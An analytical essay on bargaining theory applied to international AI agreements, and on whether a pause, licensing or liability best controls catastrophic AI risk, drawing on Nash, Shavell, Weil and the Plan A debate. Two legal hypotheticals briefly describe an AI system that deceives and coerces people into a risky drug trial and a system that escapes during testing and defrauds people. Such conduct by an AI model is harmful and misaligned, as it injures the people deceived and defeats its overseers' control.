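Choosing the policy with the largest total counts every unit of gain equally, which raises the difficulties described above. It may also fail in a negotiation, because party 1 gets only 1 of the pause's 13 units and can refuse to sign. If the payoffs are in money, party 2 could pay 7.5 to party 1 for accepting the pause. Party 1 would then have 8.5 and party 2 would have 4.5, and both would do better than under licensing. Parties that can pay each other freely therefore have good reason to choose the policy with the largest total and bargain over the payment. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, richer countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists similar inducements that researchers have proposed for an AI treaty, including joint research and a share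 of AI's benefits.

The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that only the product meets four conditions:

1. The rule never selects a deal if another is better for both parties.
2. It treats the parties alike if their positions are alike.
3. Its choice doesn't depend on the units in which each party's payoffs are measured.
4. Its choice doesn't change if the parties strike out a deal that it would not have selected.

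In practice, the product favours a switch when one party's gain grows by a larger factor than the other's shrinks. A switch from licensing to the pause would triple party 2's gain but divide party 1's by eight, so the rule rejects it. (Nash's proof also lets the parties agree to a lottery. A 68% chance of licensing and a 32% chance of the pause would have a product of about 38, higher than any single policy, but governments rarely settle laws by lottery.)

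The third condition removes the need to compare one government's gains with another's. If an analyst recorded party 1's payoffs as 10, 80 and 50 instead of 1, 8 and 5, licensing would still have the largest product. But the policy with the largest total would change from the pause to licensing, and the policy with the largest minimum would change from liability to the pause.

But this indifference to units has a drawback. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), two agents divide a pie, and one is risk-averse, valuing its share at the square root of the share's size. Maximising the Nash product gives the risk-averse agent only a third of the pie, while maximising the smaller gain would give it about 38%. A government that is more anxious to avoid leaving with nothing may therefore get less under Nash's rule, which seems unfair.

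The Nash product can also be read as a prediction of which agreement the parties will reach. In a model where two parties take turns making offers and delay hurts both, the more patient party gets more. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that if both are very patient, the result approaches the agreement with the largest Nash product. A state that expects to fall behind in AI can't be that patient.

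Maximising the smaller gain protects whoever benefits least. A related rule, named after the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, measures each party's gain as a fraction of the most it could get from any deal, then selects the policy under which the smaller fraction is largest. Liability gives party 1 five eighths of its best result and party 2 five twelfths. Under each of the other policies, one party gets less than five twelfths, so this rule selects liability too. If the parties ruled out the pause, party 2's best result would drop from 12 to 5, and the rule would select licensing. Party 2 therefore gains from keeping the pause as an option, even though the rule never selects it.

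*Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) uses all four rules as alternative ways to make an agreement fair. Negotiators who agree that a deal should be fair may still have to bargain over which rule to use.

### How the no-deal outcome changes the choice

Now suppose party 2's no-deal payoff rises from 0 to 3, perhaps because it has built more data centres. Its gains from the three deals fall to 9, 1 and 2, while party 1's stay the same. This table gives the resulting products.

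| Party 2's no-deal payoff | Pause | Licensing | Liability | Largest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 32 | 25 | Licensing |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 10 | Liability |
| 3.5 | 8.5 | 4 | 7.5 | Pause |

Both parties gain from every deal in every row, so the win-win argument supports all three policies equally. Yet the rule selects a different policy in each row, and party 2's payoff goes from 4 to 5 to 12, although the policies have not changed. Choosing the policy with the largest total would select the pause in every row, because the baseline cancels out when policies are compared.

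If party 2 can also credibly threaten to lower party 1's no-deal payoff by 3 units, party 1's gains from the pause, licensing and liability become 4, 11 and 8. The products are then 48, 44 and 40, so the rule selects the pause. Party 1 now gains 1 instead of 8 over the original no-deal outcome. Party 2 never has to carry out the threat. If carrying it out would also lower party 2's payoff by 1 unit, the products become 52, 55 and 48, and the rule selects licensing again.

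A party can raise its no-deal payoff too far. Party 2 no longer gains from licensing once its no-deal payoff is above 4, and above 5 it gains only from the pause. Party 1 might then reject the pause because it gets so little from it, even though it would gain by accepting.

### Is it fair to start from the no-deal outcome?

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used bargaining theory in 1955 to advise two imaginary neighbours, Luke and Matthew, who can hear each other's music. Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet. Each most wants to play alone. Failing that, Matthew would rather they both played at once than neither played, while Luke would rather have silence. Matthew therefore has less to fear if talks break down, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

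John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He asked instead what principles people would choose if they didn't know their place in society and so had no bargaining advantage to use.

David Gauthier defended bargaining in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), arguing that rational people have reason to keep an agreement only if they do better under it than they would without it, so a theory of justice has to start from what they would have without it. But he rejected no-deal outcomes in which someone has improved their own position by making others worse off than they would have been without that person. He illustrated this with masters who offer to free their slaves in return for continued, voluntary service. Once the coercion ends, the former slaves have no reason to keep to terms that only the coercion made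 attractive.

Gauthier would therefore disallow party 2's threat in the example above, but not its payoff of 3.5 if it achieved that by its own efforts. Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), thought this inadequate. He argued that any theory that starts from a no-deal point carries existing inequalities of power into the terms of the agreement, so people with little to offer get little, however great their need.

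Gauthier's point about compliance applies especially to treaties, because a state that would do better outside a treaty can usually leave. But the point implies only that each state must gain something. Splitting the gains by bargaining strength needs a separate argument, since all three deals in the table would give both states a reason to comply.

### Power among mutually beneficial agreements

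In a 1991 article on global communications, the political scientist Stephen Krasner examined how states make such choices. Other scholars had mostly studied how states could escape outcomes that were bad for all of them, for example by sharing information and monitoring one another. Krasner argued that in communications, states mainly disputed which point on the Pareto frontier to choose, a situation he called "life on the Pareto frontier".

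Krasner compared broadcasting, radio frequency allocation, telecommunications, and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites). In broadcasting and remote sensing, states disagreed about basic principles and power was very unequal. No international regime formed, and the stronger states did as they pleased. States did agree on rules for radio frequencies and telecommunications, where none of them could get what it wanted alone. There was little conflict at first because everyone mainly wanted to avoid interference and incompatible networks. Then new technologies changed who had power, and states began to fight over the terms. Krasner found that their relative bargaining power mainly determined the results.

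He also described how a powerful state can influence who takes part, set the rules of the negotiation, or change the payoffs, as party 2 did with its threat. Four cases from one field can't establish how often power determines which agreement is chosen, and it is hard to measure bargaining power separately from who got the agreement they wanted. Still, his cases are good evidence against assuming that states will choose the fairest or most productive agreement once they see that several would benefit them all.

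### A climate treaty that leaves every state better off

In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), the American law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach argue that a climate treaty must leave every state better off by its own judgment. They call this principle International Paretianism and defend it mainly on grounds of feasibility, because states don't join treaties that harm their interests. Among the treaties that meet this requirement, they favour the one that does most for global welfare. All three deals in the first table meet it, so their approach would select the pause because it has the highest total.

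In *Debating Climate Ethics* (2016), written with Weisbach as his opponent, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner objects that the principle invites extortion. Suppose cutting emissions would cost a large polluter 5 and save a low-lying island 20. The principle allows a treaty only if the island, or somebody else, pays the polluter at least 5 to stop causing the harm. The worse the island's prospects without a treaty, the more it would be willing to pay. Gardiner also argues that governments mostly pursue the interests of people alive now, so a treaty can benefit every state by that state's own standards and still neglect future generations.

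Posner and Weisbach can reply that the island is better off paying than drowning. That is a good reason for the island to sign, but it doesn't make the price fair or justify treating the polluter's freedom to pollute as the starting point.

### Who would gain least from a halt?

Several recent proposals would limit advanced AI internationally, and each divides the gains differently. The strictest is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>, and restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. It would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. The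 halt could last for decades.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft treaty gives up the American lead in AI. If a halt would prevent human extinction, as they believe it might, the United States still gains enormously. A government that thinks the risk is tiny would mainly see the lost lead, and on that view the United States probably gains less than China and may lose outright. Scher and colleagues judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, so their treaty would have failed Posner and Weisbach's test at that time.

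Smaller countries may gain less still. The United States and China would initially form the executive council, and members could use economic sanctions to press reluctant states to join. Suppose a small state values a world without the treaty at 5, membership at 3, and being outside under sanctions at 1. It will sign, because 3 is more than 1, even though it would prefer no treaty. Its signature shows only that membership beats the no-deal outcome that the larger powers created for it. A serious argument for the sanctions is that a single holdout could endanger everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that without worldwide enforcement, the next country would catch up with the two leaders in a couple of years.

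### A tie or a frozen lead

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a less restrictive deal called Plan A. The United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown (Axios, *First look*, 2026). They would audit each other's data centres and raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). Astral Codex Ten's author, who contributed some of the plan's text, says its creators expect China to agree partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie is attractive.

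If so, the United States gains less than China from Plan A, at least in relative power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China would see it that way. It estimates the American lead at perhaps eight months and points out that China is ahead in areas including batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. One of the plan's creators replied that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal, and that the United States would become more interested in one if China caught up.

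*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, two states each choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if both fear catastrophe enough, but in some cases the leader pauses while the follower races for a small chance of overtaking. The difference is that a leader who pauses in this model is still likely to win, whereas Plan A is meant to end in a tie. An agreement gives less to the follower if it preserves the lead and less to the leader if it removes the lead.

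Withdrawal clauses can also favour one party over another. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends limiting training for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would decide when to relax the limit. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He assumes that NATO members and China would sign and that the United States is about seven months ahead. If either the United States or China withdrew, the other would have four months to respond, but the United States would also have its lead. China would therefore be less well protected unless the limit had narrowed the gap.

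Under Plan A, other countries would follow the rules as something close to non-voting observers, in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. The blog calls this "a nice gesture" and not strictly necessary, since these countries can do little with AI on their own. They might still become much richer than they would without a deal. But their share would depend on the generosity of the two leaders, and Barry and Gardiner object to this kind of agreement.

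*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also complains that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between governments beyond bargaining and threats. One of the plan's creators replied that even this loose arrangement would be a significant improvement over the status quo, though he invited suggestions for a better one. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a deal with fair procedures would also improve on the status quo.

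### Bargaining before the talks begin

Countries can change the no-deal outcome long before they negotiate. In a post about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues for tighter American controls on China's access to computing power, and suggests that the United States is most likely to succeed in engaging China on safety if it does so from a position of strength. In bargaining terms, such controls make having no deal worse for China and better for the United States, so China should be willing to accept less favourable terms.

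*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a state far enough ahead in the race may prefer to stay out of a treaty, though it finds that even a state with an 80% chance of winning could plausibly gain by joining. It suggests that the follower could offer concessions to a reluctant leader. Gardiner's objection applies here, since the follower would be rewarding the leader for no longer endangering them both. The leader could reply that the follower is also contributing to the danger by racing.

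The party that gains least can also determine whether any deal is workable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries that will race if they reach no deal. The race is worth 1.0 to each country and a mutual pause is worth 2.5, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it goes undetected for long enough, and otherwise falls back to 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%.

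At the start of the pause, enough monitoring to achieve this costs each country about 0.86, leaving it a net gain of 0.64. If monitoring cost one country twice as much, that country would have to pay 1.72 for a gain of 1.5, so it would refuse, however much the other country stood to benefit. The other country could secure the agreement by paying at least 0.22 of the 1.72 in advance.

The gains also shrink with time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could catch up faster, and monitoring would have to detect it sooner. In Gan's example, sufficient monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after about 19 months, or after about 32 months if monitoring is half as expensive. Plan A's full pause would last five years. The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides some of them, so these figures are not forecasts. But the example shows how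 a deal that benefits both countries at signing can stop benefiting them while they are still complying.

The United States and China have so far agreed on much less. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that neither leader seemed interested in the slowdown that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted. Three days later, Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) accused the American companies of trying to maintain their market dominance. If the Chinese government shared this view, it would expect a slowdown to preserve the American lead and would have little reason to accept one without a promise of parity.

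The United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the American treasury secretary said in November that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither commitment requires the two governments to agree on how far ahead either country may be in AI.

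## How do a pause, licensing and liability compare with one another?

Adding up gains or dividing them fairly requires an estimate of what a pause, licensing and liability would each achieve. Economists have compared liability with regulation since at least the 1980s. The arguments about pausing AI are newer, and people who worry about the same risks still disagree about a pause.

### Liability against licensing: four factors

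*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether a party could pay for all the harm it caused, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

AI developers almost certainly understand their models better than a licensing agency would, which is a reason to prefer liability to licensing. An agency can require only the precautions it knows about, but a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to use everything it knows. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that agencies are slow to adopt new technology and tend to defer to the companies they regulate. Developers' knowledge is a weaker reason to prefer liability when the harm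 is catastrophic, because developers don't know how to make extremely capable systems safe either.

A company that can't pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose releasing a model carries a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $2 billion. If the developer could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $40 million. A precaution that costs $100 million and halves the risk would save society $1 billion on average but the developer only $20 million. The developer would therefore have no financial reason to take the precaution under liability alone, but a licensing agency that knew about it could require it.

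Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also examines whether companies could pay a $20 billion bill, because that is roughly the most cover insurers could offer one company. Trout, who works for a firm that underwrites AI risks, finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it and that small startups could not. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic might manage by raising more money, but his revenue figures for them are out of date: about $2 billion annualised for Anthropic and a projected $13 billion for OpenAI in 2025. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put their combined revenue at $100 billion a year by July 2026. Both could now probably survive a $20 billion judgment, but $1 trillion is more than the net assets of even the largest companies Trout examined.

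Insurance currently fills little of this gap. Trout notes that existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could cover AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and that larger ones are nearly uninsurable.

Liability also depends on victims being able to sue. They usually can when one system injures identifiable people, but not when a catastrophe has destroyed the courts. Some harms are also caused too indirectly for any court to assign liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes a case in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something harmful. Meta has contributed to the harm, but nobody could plausibly hold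 it liable.

Running costs favour liability over regulation for ordinary accidents. Shavell, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that courts examine a company's conduct only if harm occurs, while regulators must check it either way. But Ball cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money paid out in injury lawsuits, compared with 85% under the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

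Licensing frontier AI would cover few companies, so inspecting them all would cost little compared with an expected harm of $2 billion. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares licences for AI chips with the rules on controlled drugs. Those rules require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14.

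For catastrophic AI harm, knowledge and running costs therefore favour liability somewhat, but the limits on what companies can pay and whom victims can sue strongly favour licensing. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* defends a similar split in existing law, where liability controls most ordinary accidents and regulation plays a larger part in controlling hazards to health and the environment.

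### Charging developers for near misses

Weil, a law professor, nevertheless wants liability to be the main way of governing AI. He proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI with blasting dynamite or keeping a tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer that follows established safety practices owes nothing, so it has little reason to invent better ones. Strict liability would give it a reason, and courts would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field.

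Weil would deal with harms too large to pay for by adding punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a catastrophe could easily have happened. In his example, an AI system deceives and coerces 100 people into joining a risky drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The developer would pay $10 million in compensation and $2 billion in punitive damages, or an extra $20 million to each participant.

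However, $2 billion covers the full expected harm only if running such a risk always leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If that happens one time in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion, which is already Trout's limit for insurance, and at one time in a hundred it would have to be $200 billion. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely.

Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this and suggests making punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the risk of the near miss is linked to the risk of the catastrophe. A developer would then gain most from precautions that reduce both risks. But a court would have to judge how close that link is for a type of catastrophe that has never happened.

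American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are many times the compensation. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1. He replies that legislators could change the rules. He also argues that every policy needs an estimate of the risk, and that a jury has better evidence for its estimate than a regulator does because it knows how a particular system failed. That is fair, but the jury's task is harder in one respect, because it has to put a figure on the risk, while an agency needs to know only whether the risk is above its limit. A jury that chose 0.02% instead of 0.2% would cut the award by nine tenths.

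Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. They worry that courts adapt too slowly and that overconfident developers will ignore the threat of a lawsuit. In reply, Weil proposes writing the liability rules into statute now and requiring insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A talk that Harvard (2026) announced for February shows that he still favoured this combination.

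Compulsory insurance gives insurers part of a licensing agency's job, since a developer could release its model only if it bought cover or raised enough capital to do without it. Weil calls this a hybrid. Trout recommends a narrow version in which a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers it insures, covers only catastrophic risks. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer.

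### Approval, testing and liability in an economic model

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares several regimes with the choices of a planner who counts everyone's welfare. In the model, a developer decides how novel to make an AI system. More novelty makes the system more useful but its side effects less certain. The developer can release it to everyone immediately, or first test it on a small group to learn how harmful it is and then decide. The harm falls on *N* households as well as the developer, but the developer considers only its own share, so it is willing to release a system *N* + 1 times as harmful as the planner would accept.

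Requiring official approval does not solve the problem, as an invented example shows. A modest system brings benefits of 10 and harm of 2. A novel system brings benefits of 30 and is equally likely to cause harm of 25 or 100. The developer collects all the benefits as revenue, and a regulator tests each system and approves it if its benefits exceed its harm.

The novel system has a 50% chance of approval, so it brings the developer 15 on average, compared with 10 from the modest one. The developer chooses the novel system even though it is worth 2.5 to society on average and the modest one is worth 8. Requiring approval blocks the worst outcome, but the developer still ignores the harm of 25 from an approved system.

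If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would earn 8 from the modest system and 2.5 from the novel one, so it would choose the modest one. In the full model, unlimited liability also leads the developer to make every decision as the planner would.

The result changes if a developer never has to pay more than its revenue. If the novel system is the only one available, a developer that releases it untested collects 30 and pays out either 25 or 30. Its average profit is 2.5, while society loses 32.5 on average. Compulsory testing prevents the untested release. The table summarises the model's results.

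| Regime | How novel a system to develop | Whether to test first | Whether to release it after the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and official approval, no liability | Too novel | Regulator decides | Regulator decides |
| Compulsory testing, no liability | Not optimal | Optimal* | Not optimal |
| Liability up to revenue | Not optimal | Not optimal | Optimal |
| Compulsory testing, liability up to revenue | Optimal* | Optimal* | Optimal |
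| Unlimited liability | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

*If testing is better than immediate release.

Real companies have limited funds, so Guerreiro and colleagues recommend combining compulsory testing with liability. Testing delays even systems that are safe enough to release immediately, but they expect the loss to be small because tests are usually short. A licence that also covered training could instead limit novelty directly, if the regulator knew the right limit.

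These results depend on tests revealing the harm perfectly and on the harm stopping when the developer withdraws the system. The combination would fail if a model behaved well in tests and badly afterwards. Guerreiro and colleagues also analyse a version in which nobody can test a system in advance or withdraw it afterwards. In that version, a legal limit on novelty is enough to reach the optimum if the regulator sets it correctly. A pause is a crude limit of this kind, so the case for a pause is stronger when tests reveal less.

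### A pause against licensing

Advocates of a pause doubt that anyone can yet make the judgements that licensing requires. Scher and colleagues want a treaty to halt work on superintelligence until developers can build it safely. They accept that the treaty would hurt industry and financial markets, and that its inspections might leak sensitive information. Weil supports their premise, though not their treaty, writing that only a global ban above some level of capability could ensure safety.

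How good would the tests have to be? Suppose one new model in five is dangerous, releasing a dangerous model costs 100, and releasing a safe one brings 10. Releasing every model is worth −12 on average, and a pause is worth 0. A licensing agency's tests wrongly reject 10% of safe models and catch a share *c* of dangerous ones, so licensing is worth

7.2 − 20(1 − *c*).

Licensing beats the status quo if the tests catch more than 4% of dangerous models, but it beats the pause only if they catch more than 64%. As in the break-even example, a rival policy is much harder to beat than the status quo. If the tests catch 50% today and research could raise that to 90%, the best plan may be a pause followed by licensing.

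In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments approve frontier models somewhat as they approve aircraft. In September he also called for a slowdown, which he thought could allow a year or two for research on controlling, understanding and testing AI.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the value of such a delay. He considers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Following the AI Futures Project's judgements, he assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

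Suppose a developer spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows the full-speed development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the developer needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, for the research on that path and can keep using the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 2%, or to 8% if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and get no services until month 30.

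Gan also studies a ceiling on risk, which resembles a licensing rule that slows a developer down whenever the monthly chance of catastrophe reaches a limit. Under a pause of fixed length, the remaining danger depends on how productive safety research is, while under a ceiling that fixes the danger, the length of the delay depends on it. In Gan's scenario, a ceiling that causes a one-year delay on the central assumptions would cause a delay of 25 months if safety research were half as productive, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

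Gan then tried ten versions of how safety research works, readjusting the rules each time. A pause devoted to safety research reduced the chance of catastrophe by between 21 and 68 percentage points. The ceiling's effect ranged from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase. A ceiling slows development only once the danger is high, so if the extra time produces little useful research, it just keeps a dangerous model in use for longer. Gan describes his figures as judgements, not estimates, but they suggest that a pause is more reliable when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. A ceiling also requires someone to measure the risk every month.

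### How a pause could backfire

A country that pauses alone may lose its lead. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A licence that delayed each model by a few weeks would carry much less of this risk. A joint pause also reduces the risk, but it needs an agreement that lasts.

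Such agreements often don't last. Astral Codex Ten, which supports Plan A, the proposed slowdown by the United States and China, cites the New START arms treaty, which Russia and the United States let expire in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A government could also hide chips. The plan's creators think inspectors would find 98.5% of them, and that a country using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous breakthrough. Meanwhile, training would become cheaper, until people could build dangerous systems on equipment too small to monitor. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two countries must achieve their goals for a slowdown within a decade or two.

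Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* identifies a different danger in letting chips accumulate while governments hold back software. Under Plan A, computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a burst of AI self-improvement about five times faster. A burst that would otherwise have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Companies would also have a stock of published but banned algorithms, which a cheat could use at once.

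Plan A proposes that each country put its data centres where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that either government would destroy them. If the United States cheated, China could wreck most of both economies or join the race with its own data centres intact, and joining the race would look much less damaging. Forethought leans towards freezing the supply of hardware and letting software improve slowly, though it isn't sure that this would be safer. It also thinks the problem matters a great deal to someone who puts the risk of extinction without a pause at 10%, but little to someone who puts it at 99%.

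Gan's model partly contradicts this worry. In it, a 12-month pause at the start of the period lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the extra computing power lets the developer get through the later, more dangerous stages faster. The same pause starting after about month 13 raises the chance. But Gan assumes that faster progress doesn't make each advance more dangerous. He acknowledges that faster progress after a pause could add risk if that assumption is wrong, and Forethought thinks it is.

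In 2026 the economist Robin Hanson, who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, argued against a pause, partly because he sees little reason to expect dramatic progress in controlling AI soon. One of his readers replied that developers in a hurry neglect safety measures they already know about, and that such mistakes account for nearly half the risk of an unregulated race. If the reader is right, a slowdown could help even without a breakthrough.

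Both a pause and licensing can concentrate power. In a passage quoted by a reader of Astral Codex Ten, people who regard AI as a normal technology argue that restricting who can build it may help contain a superintelligence but increases market concentration, which makes more ordinary abuses worse. Ball similarly worries that doctors, lawyers and media companies could lobby a central regulator to block AI products that compete with them. These objections favour liability, which doesn't require anyone's permission in advance.

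Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project knows most of these objections and still supports a slowdown. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he called a verified deal between the United States and China the least bad plan he knew of. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi does not endorse the plan as written but wants people to work seriously on its details.

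### A pause against liability

Liability works mainly by changing what companies do beforehand, so irreversible harm doesn't automatically make it ineffective, even though compensation is useless after extinction. One of Hanson's readers argues that a superintelligent system could do irreversible damage within days, before any court could act, and would not itself fear a fine. Weil's punitive damages would instead make the developer pay for a catastrophic risk after a near miss, while everyone was still alive. Liability fails if the catastrophe comes without a near miss, or if the developer doesn't expect to pay.

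*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why fear of the catastrophe may not restrain developers either. In its model of a race between two developers, both suffer if AI goes wrong, whoever released it. The shared loss therefore cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. Let *π* be the chance that the AI is safe, *S* the follower's share of its value, *I* the cost of leading, and *D* a penalty that only the leader risks. A developer will release the AI once its value exceeds

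[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / [*π*(1 − 2*S*)].

Suppose there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, the follower gets 20% of the value, and leading costs 1. With no penalty, the developer releases the AI once it is worth about 2. With a penalty of 10, it waits until the AI is worth about 4.9. Nobody could collect the penalty after extinction, so it has to be triggered earlier, and the paper suggests applying it when a developer releases a system without an independent safety certificate. Such a penalty is essentially a licensing rule. When the harm is irreversible, liability may therefore work best as a way to enforce licensing.

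The case for liability over a pause is that liability lets useful development continue. Weil argues that strict liability, properly applied, discourages only activities whose risks exceed their expected benefits, whereas a pause stops safe and dangerous projects alike. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a halt ten years ago might have prevented AlphaFold, an AI system that has greatly helped biomedical research. Another replied that a law against superintelligence need not cover such narrow systems, which is true if legislators can distinguish the two well.

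A pause also has drawbacks even if the danger turns out to be small. It is therefore better suited to cases where irreversible harm is highly probable, while liability is better suited to harms that courts can value in money and developers can learn from.

### Policies that combine and policies that trade off

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both generally works best. The developer from the earlier example illustrates why. It faces a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and can pay at most $20 billion. A licensing agency knows about the $100 million precaution that halves the risk. The developer also knows about another precaution, which costs $5 million and halves the remaining risk.

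| Regime | Precautions taken | Expected harm remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | $2 billion |
| Liability alone | $5 million | $1 billion |
| Licensing alone | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Both | Both | $500 million |

Under liability alone, the cheap precaution pays for itself by saving the developer $20 million in expected damages, but the expensive one does not pay for itself. Licensing alone makes the developer take the expensive precaution but gives it no reason to add one the agency doesn't know about. With both policies, the cheap precaution still saves the developer $10 million, and society benefits from both precautions.

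A pause can also work alongside the other two policies. The Sanders–Casar bill would put a pause before licensing, and Plan A combines a slowdown with licensed data centres. During a pause on more powerful systems, liability could still cover harm from existing ones. But a pause would mean fewer near misses from new systems. Courts under Weil's proposal would need those near misses as evidence, and a licensing agency could learn from them.

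Other combinations weaken one policy to strengthen another. Under Ball's plan, the government would authorise several competing private bodies to certify that AI developers meet a high standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, but not from all liability. Ball thinks, for example, that a company whose system escaped during testing and defrauded people should still face a lawsuit.

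Ball compares AI with telephones and electricity. A fraudster's victims can't sue the phone company, and he argues that a developer can't reasonably bear the cost of everything people do with a technology as general as intelligence. But developers could do a lot about misuse, such as monitoring for illegal requests. The bargain is good for the public if certifiers can check the most important precautions, but bad if developers know of better ones and no longer have a reason to take them. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, which doesn't include criminals or mistaken juries, compulsory testing without liability leads to the wrong choice of novelty.

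The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made a similar trade for American nuclear power. It capped operators' liability and required them to buy insurance up to the cap, while the government regulated safety directly. Van der Merwe and his co-authors suggest it as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe but not how to make AI safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves.

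Even an ordinary licensing law could create such a trade-off. Ball notes that many states give companies a defence against lawsuits if their products complied with federal standards. If an AI licence worked the same way, licensing would also reduce liability, and the benefit of using both would shrink.

For each policy, the table lists the answers to factual questions that would support ranking it first. Someone whose answers come from different columns has a reason to prefer a combination of policies.

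| Question | Favours a pause | Favours licensing | Favours liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone judge a model's safety before release? | Not yet, but a year or two of research would help greatly | Officials or independent testers can catch most dangerous models | Developers can judge it far better than officials |
| How bad are the worst likely harms? | Irreversible, with no known precaution that would prevent them | Too large for developers to pay for, but known precautions would prevent them | Small enough for developers and insurers to pay for, and easy to trace |
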